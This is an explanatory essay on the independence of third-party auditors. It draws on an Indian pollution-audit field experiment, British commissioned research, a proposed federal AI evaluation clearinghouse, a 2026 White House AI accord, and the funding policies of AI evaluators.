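American reactor owners pay for most outside reviews of their plants through fees, but the regulator picks the reviewer. In most industries the company picks and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. A field experiment in India measured how much false reporting this arrangement produced and tested a remedy.

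### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required private audits of industrial plants that could pollute heavily. An audit firm visits each plant three times a year, measures pollutants in its air and waste water, and reports to the state's pollution control board. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to change the system for some plants and compare the results.

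On paper, the existing rules were strict. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors for false reports. It could also close a plant or have its electricity cut off, and in the year before the study about 10% of the plants had their utilities cut off at least once.

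But plants chose and paid their auditors. Plants and auditors both told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200–300). Plants under the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

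The researchers started with 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and put half of them, chosen at random, under a new system. After removing plants that turned out not to need an audit, they had 473, of which 233 were in the treated group and 240 in the control group. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each treated plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
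2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

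### Reports and emissions

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of control plants. The results below are approximate and combine all the pollutants.

| | Control plants | Treated plants |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to spot checks | 56% | 62% |
| False reports of compliance | 29% | 5% |

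The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The clearest sign of cheating was in readings of airborne particles from boilers. Auditors at control plants reported 73% of these readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, but spot checks found only 19% in that range. The auditors also missed some very clean plants, apparently because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

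About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treated plants, a unit based on how widely readings vary. For organic pollution in untreated waste water, that would be a difference of about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with an average of 191 and a legal limit of 30. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. Part of the effect comes from a few extremely dirty control plants, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

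Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board punished violations. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the board's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, the figure was under 10%. Honest reports therefore mainly changed the behaviour of plants that faced severe penalties. Similarly, an honest AI evaluation is unlikely to change much if nobody can penalise the developer.

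### Which part of the new system worked?

Every treated plant got random assignment, central payment and spot checks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It is evidence for the combination and doesn't show that a common fund alone would work.

Fifteen audit firms worked in both groups in the second year, and these firms reported more pollution at their treated plants than at their control plants. Neither better auditors joining the new system nor auditors having more money can explain that difference. Reported pollution at treated plants also rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, although the researchers didn't assign it at random.

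The parts probably depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone else pays them. If nobody checks the readings, a plant can bribe the auditor it has been assigned. If the fee is less than an honest audit costs, auditors have a reason to make up the readings.

The study lasted only two years, and the authors warn that the spot-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Pollution is also easier to check than an AI model's abilities, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney, while two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model gives serious help with a cyberattack.

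### When the government is the client

The people who assigned and paid the auditors in Gujarat wanted accurate readings, but a government that commissions research on its own policies may prefer a flattering result. In *Evaluation under contract* (2014), the LSE GV314 Group surveyed 205 academics who had recently completed commissioned research for British government departments. It found that departments made considerable efforts to get politically useful results, but that researchers mostly seemed to resist.

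According to LSE (2013), which summarised the study, the group also interviewed 22 researchers and found the strongest evidence of influence at the very start of projects. Times Higher Education's *Government-commissioned researchers 'leaned on'* quotes a respondent who said civil servants had entirely changed the choice of case studies, so that people sympathetic to the policy were more likely to appear. A researcher can analyse such a sample honestly and still reach a misleading conclusion. The equivalent in AI would be an agency that picks which models or risks an evaluator examines.

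The survey's main weakness is that researchers were judging their own integrity, and few people like to admit that they gave in to pressure, so the GV314 Group recommends caution. Academics are also better placed to resist than most AI evaluators, since a university usually goes on paying a professor who has annoyed a government department. But an official would find it harder to soften a test score than a paragraph about whether a training scheme went well.

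Even a researcher who resists can't make the client publish promptly. Sir Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal court judge, examined this problem in *Missing Evidence* (2016), a report for Sense about Science, a campaign group of which he was a trustee. The report's foreword estimates that the British government spent about £2.5 billion a year on research for policy. Times Higher Education's *Publish research promptly, not when it suits you, ministers told* (2016) reports that the inquiry found no recent case of a department permanently withholding a study, but widespread examples of delay for political reasons.

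Much of the problem was poor record-keeping. According to The Independent, eleven departments could not give the inquiry a list of the research they had commissioned, and seven of them said they didn't hold the information centrally and gathering it would cost too much. Some civil servants resorted to Google to find their own departments' studies. Rutter, in *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, concluded that Sedley had found incompetence rather than the conspiracy he was looking for.

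These findings about motive are reassuring, but incompetence can keep a report from the public as effectively as censorship can. An outsider also can't easily tell a deliberate delay from a careless one if nobody knows which studies exist. The badly titled contract notices that DSIT published for AISI's work are a problem for the same reason, because they make it harder to find out which studies exist.

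AI evaluations go out of date quickly, so delay harms them more than it harms most policy research. In 2026, CAISSI stopped issuing public reports on its model reviews, which was a more direct restriction than most of those Sedley described.

Sedley wanted departments to publish research as soon as it was finished. When the House of Lords asked about the inquiry a year later, Lord Young of Cookham replied for the government that departments could already publish research on a single website, GOV.UK, and that officials were making it easier to find (Hansard's *Wednesday 28th June 2017* (2017)). His answer did not address when departments should publish. An AI agency could do better by listing every evaluation it commissions on the day it signs the contract, with a publication date that it can postpone only by publicly giving a reason.

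### The proposed clearinghouse

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a new federal body to act as an intermediary between AI developers and their auditors. The body would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect an opt-in fee from the industry, and assign auditors to audits. The government would directly oversee the auditing firms.

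The memo contrasts AI with cars, toys, aircraft and medicines, whose makers can't simply certify their own products as safe. It claims that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies and the vendors they select. This is overstated, since AISI and CAISI also test models, but the contrast is real because neither can force a developer to submit one.

An audit might go like this. The developer, the sums and some of the details are invented.

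1. Eight evaluators apply for accreditation and meet the clearinghouse's standards.
2. Larkmoor, a developer, opts in and pays $5 million a year into the fund. Five other companies do the same, which brings the fund to $30 million.
3. When Larkmoor has a new model ready, the clearinghouse excludes three evaluators that have business with the company and assigns one of the remaining five.
4. The evaluator tests the model for six weeks. It receives a fixed $2 million from the fund, whatever it finds.
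5. The evaluator reports that the model's safeguards against misuse in biology are easy to defeat. Larkmoor can't dismiss it or withhold the fee.
6. Officials review the evaluator's work and can withdraw its accreditation if the work was poor.

This arrangement is close to the first two parts of the Gujarat system. A fixed fee that covered the full cost of the work would also stop evaluators from undercutting one another. The memo's four main recommendations don't include spot checks or a bonus for accuracy, although government oversight could include both. The clearinghouse could pay a second evaluator to repeat a fifth of the tests on the same version of a model. For released models, the second evaluator could use an ordinary customer account so the developer wouldn't know about the check.

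A bonus would be harder to design. Paying evaluators more for matching a second team's results would give them a reason to choose easy, standard tests over new ones that might reveal something. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative: the client changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, the clearinghouse could hide a fault in a practice model and reward evaluators who find it.

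Random assignment also works less well with few evaluators. More audit firms volunteered for the Gujarat scheme than it could use, whereas Larkmoor's audit had only five candidates, and perhaps only two of them would know much biology. New evaluators would need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex fields an auditor might keep the same client for several years, which would save time but give the auditor and client longer to become friendly.

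#### What happens if companies can opt out?

The largest difference from Gujarat is that the treated plants there had no choice about taking part. In the example, Larkmoor couldn't dismiss its evaluator, so the evaluator would have less reason to please it. But Larkmoor could leave the clearinghouse the following year, and the fund would lose $5 million, a sixth of its income. The clearinghouse's managers would know this when they set the standards, and might prefer standards that no large member found too burdensome.

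Careless companies are also the most likely to stay out of a voluntary scheme. In Gujarat, about 30% of plants submitted no audit in a typical year of the study, even though they risked closure. There were signs that especially dirty plants were missing from the control group's reports. Membership of a voluntary scheme would probably be more skewed, because staying out would carry no legal penalty.

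Supporters can reply that AI has only a handful of leading developers, so customers, insurers and journalists would notice if one stayed out and might take its absence as a bad sign. This pressure to join could work better on AI developers than on hundreds of little-known textile factories. But joining is a weak signal of good behaviour if a company can withdraw just before a bad report. Members should therefore commit for several years and pay in advance, and the clearinghouse should publicly list every audit that has begun, including those a company abandoned.

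The government could also make opting out expensive without a general AI law. If agencies bought models only from members, a developer that left would risk losing its federal business. A $5 million fee would be small compared with the Pentagon's agreements with leading AI companies.

The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so private auditors should do the technical work while agencies oversee them. But the clearinghouse would be federal too, so it could also lack independence. An administration that disliked a developer could assign it the harshest evaluator, or threaten the accreditation of an evaluator that was too lenient. The proposal calls for neutral assignment, but a public lottery among qualified evaluators would be safer because officials would have as little choice of evaluator as the companies.

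### Auditors under the White House accord

The day after the Federation of American Scientists published the proposal, President Trump released an accord under which companies would arrange their own audits. *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (Singh, 2026) describes a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It asks each company to engage an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the company's AI controls and monitoring systems work as intended. An independent committee of the company's board would receive the auditor's reports.

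In December the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to hire their auditors by the 31st of that month. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their controls in place, so an auditor could start a month before there is a complete standard to audit against. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so some committees may review compliance before any audit is complete.

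The audits are also narrow in scope. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's monitoring works as intended, even if the company never intended it to catch much. The accord has the companies meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the audited companies will help decide what counts as good enough.

| | Treated plants in Gujarat | Proposed clearinghouse | White House accord |
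|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | Clearinghouse | Company |
| Who pays | Central pool of study money | Industry fund | Company |
| Can a company stay out? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who acts on a bad report | Regulator with power to close plants | Depends on other laws | Company's board |

The accord resembles the old system in Gujarat, which had certified auditors, limits on repeat business and legal penalties, and still produced false reports of compliance for 29% of readings. AI companies and large audit firms have more to lose from a scandal than a textile factory and its local auditor, so the comparison may be too harsh. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in concentrated markets, but add that recent American history suggests it isn't enough without oversight by a regulator. Their evidence includes a comparison of credit ratings for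 the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Some auditors want rules too. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor's commentary in Federal News Network, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from rivals who undercut them. The author has a commercial interest in such rules, but the prices in Gujarat support the argument. Plants there could buy a report for less than it cost to take the measurements, so an honest firm could hardly compete.

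The companies could improve the arrangement without waiting for Congress. They could agree on a list of qualified auditors and hire from it at random on three-year contracts, with no right to dismiss the auditors. They could also publish each auditor's conclusions alongside the board's reply. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn its steps into law later, and legislators would learn from such a trial what to require.

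### Evaluators' policies on company money

Some evaluators avoid the problem by refusing developers' money. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, has accepted no funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of leading ones. Most of its money comes from foundations and individual donors.

METR is still not fully independent of the companies. It uses large amounts of free computing credits from them for evaluations, research and engineering, and it needs their cooperation to examine unreleased models or internal systems. A developer unhappy with a report could stop providing either. METR says it discloses any conflicts of interest that it can't remove from its assessments, which lets readers make some allowance for them.

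METR does take money from governments. It lists AISI among its funders and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European Commission's AI Office on methods for assessing loss of control. One lot in the Commission's tender covers the same subject, so METR may well be on the winning team. Its refusal of company money makes it a more suitable contractor for a regulator, because a developer facing a fine couldn't claim that a rival had paid for the evidence.

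The policy is expensive. In an online post, Elizabeth Barnes of METR explained that the organisation has to compete with leading AI companies for the people it needs. If developers pay no fees, donors or governments must cover those salaries.

Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price, at least until the field develops better mechanisms, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the result, as well as other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation.

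These rules deal with the crudest kinds of influence, but they can't remove the hope of repeat business, because a developer may pay in full for a critical report and then hire someone else next time. The same hope encouraged false reports in Gujarat, although Apollo differs in that it publishes much of its research and has a scientific reputation to protect. A developer could reduce the temptation by signing a contract that covers its next several models, so that Apollo wouldn't lose the client over one bad result.

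### Four sources of money

Developers can afford to have every important model tested, and it seems fair that they should pay for checks on products they profit from. They can also give an auditor they have hired access to internal systems that they would hesitate to show one they had not. The main objection is that a company can shop around for a lenient auditor. As long as a developer can choose and dismiss its auditor, a favourable report it has paid for is weak evidence, although an unfavourable one deserves attention.

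The best reason for governments to pay for evaluations is that a public agency can back them with legal power. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the body receiving the reports could close them. A government can also require tests that no company would volunteer for. But it may steer the questions or withhold the findings, as British departments did with policy research. This objection is strongest where the agency has made no commitment to publish and where it has its own reasons to protect the developer, for example because it is a customer.

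Pooled fees make the industry pay without letting any single company reward or punish its auditor. They have the best experimental support of the four options, but they were tested only alongside other changes, and researchers supplied the money in the pool. The most serious objection is that companies can leave a voluntary fund, and only a law can make it compulsory. Even then, payers can lobby for lower charges, as the caps on American nuclear review fees show. A compulsory fee would still be better than a voluntary one, because a company could escape it only by getting the law changed in public.

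Philanthropy is well suited to questions that neither companies nor governments want to ask, and it can fund work years before a law exists. A foundation can let an evaluator publish everything, but it can't make a developer give evaluators access, and its own priorities determine which risks get attention. Donors may also hold shares in AI companies, so evaluators should check their donors' investments as well as their employers.

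Donors could make good use of that freedom in 2027 by paying for spot checks on the auditors that companies hire under the accord. An evaluator with charitable funding could repeat tests on released models without anyone's permission. But it would need a company to give it access before it could check the internal monitoring that auditors are supposed to assess under the accord.
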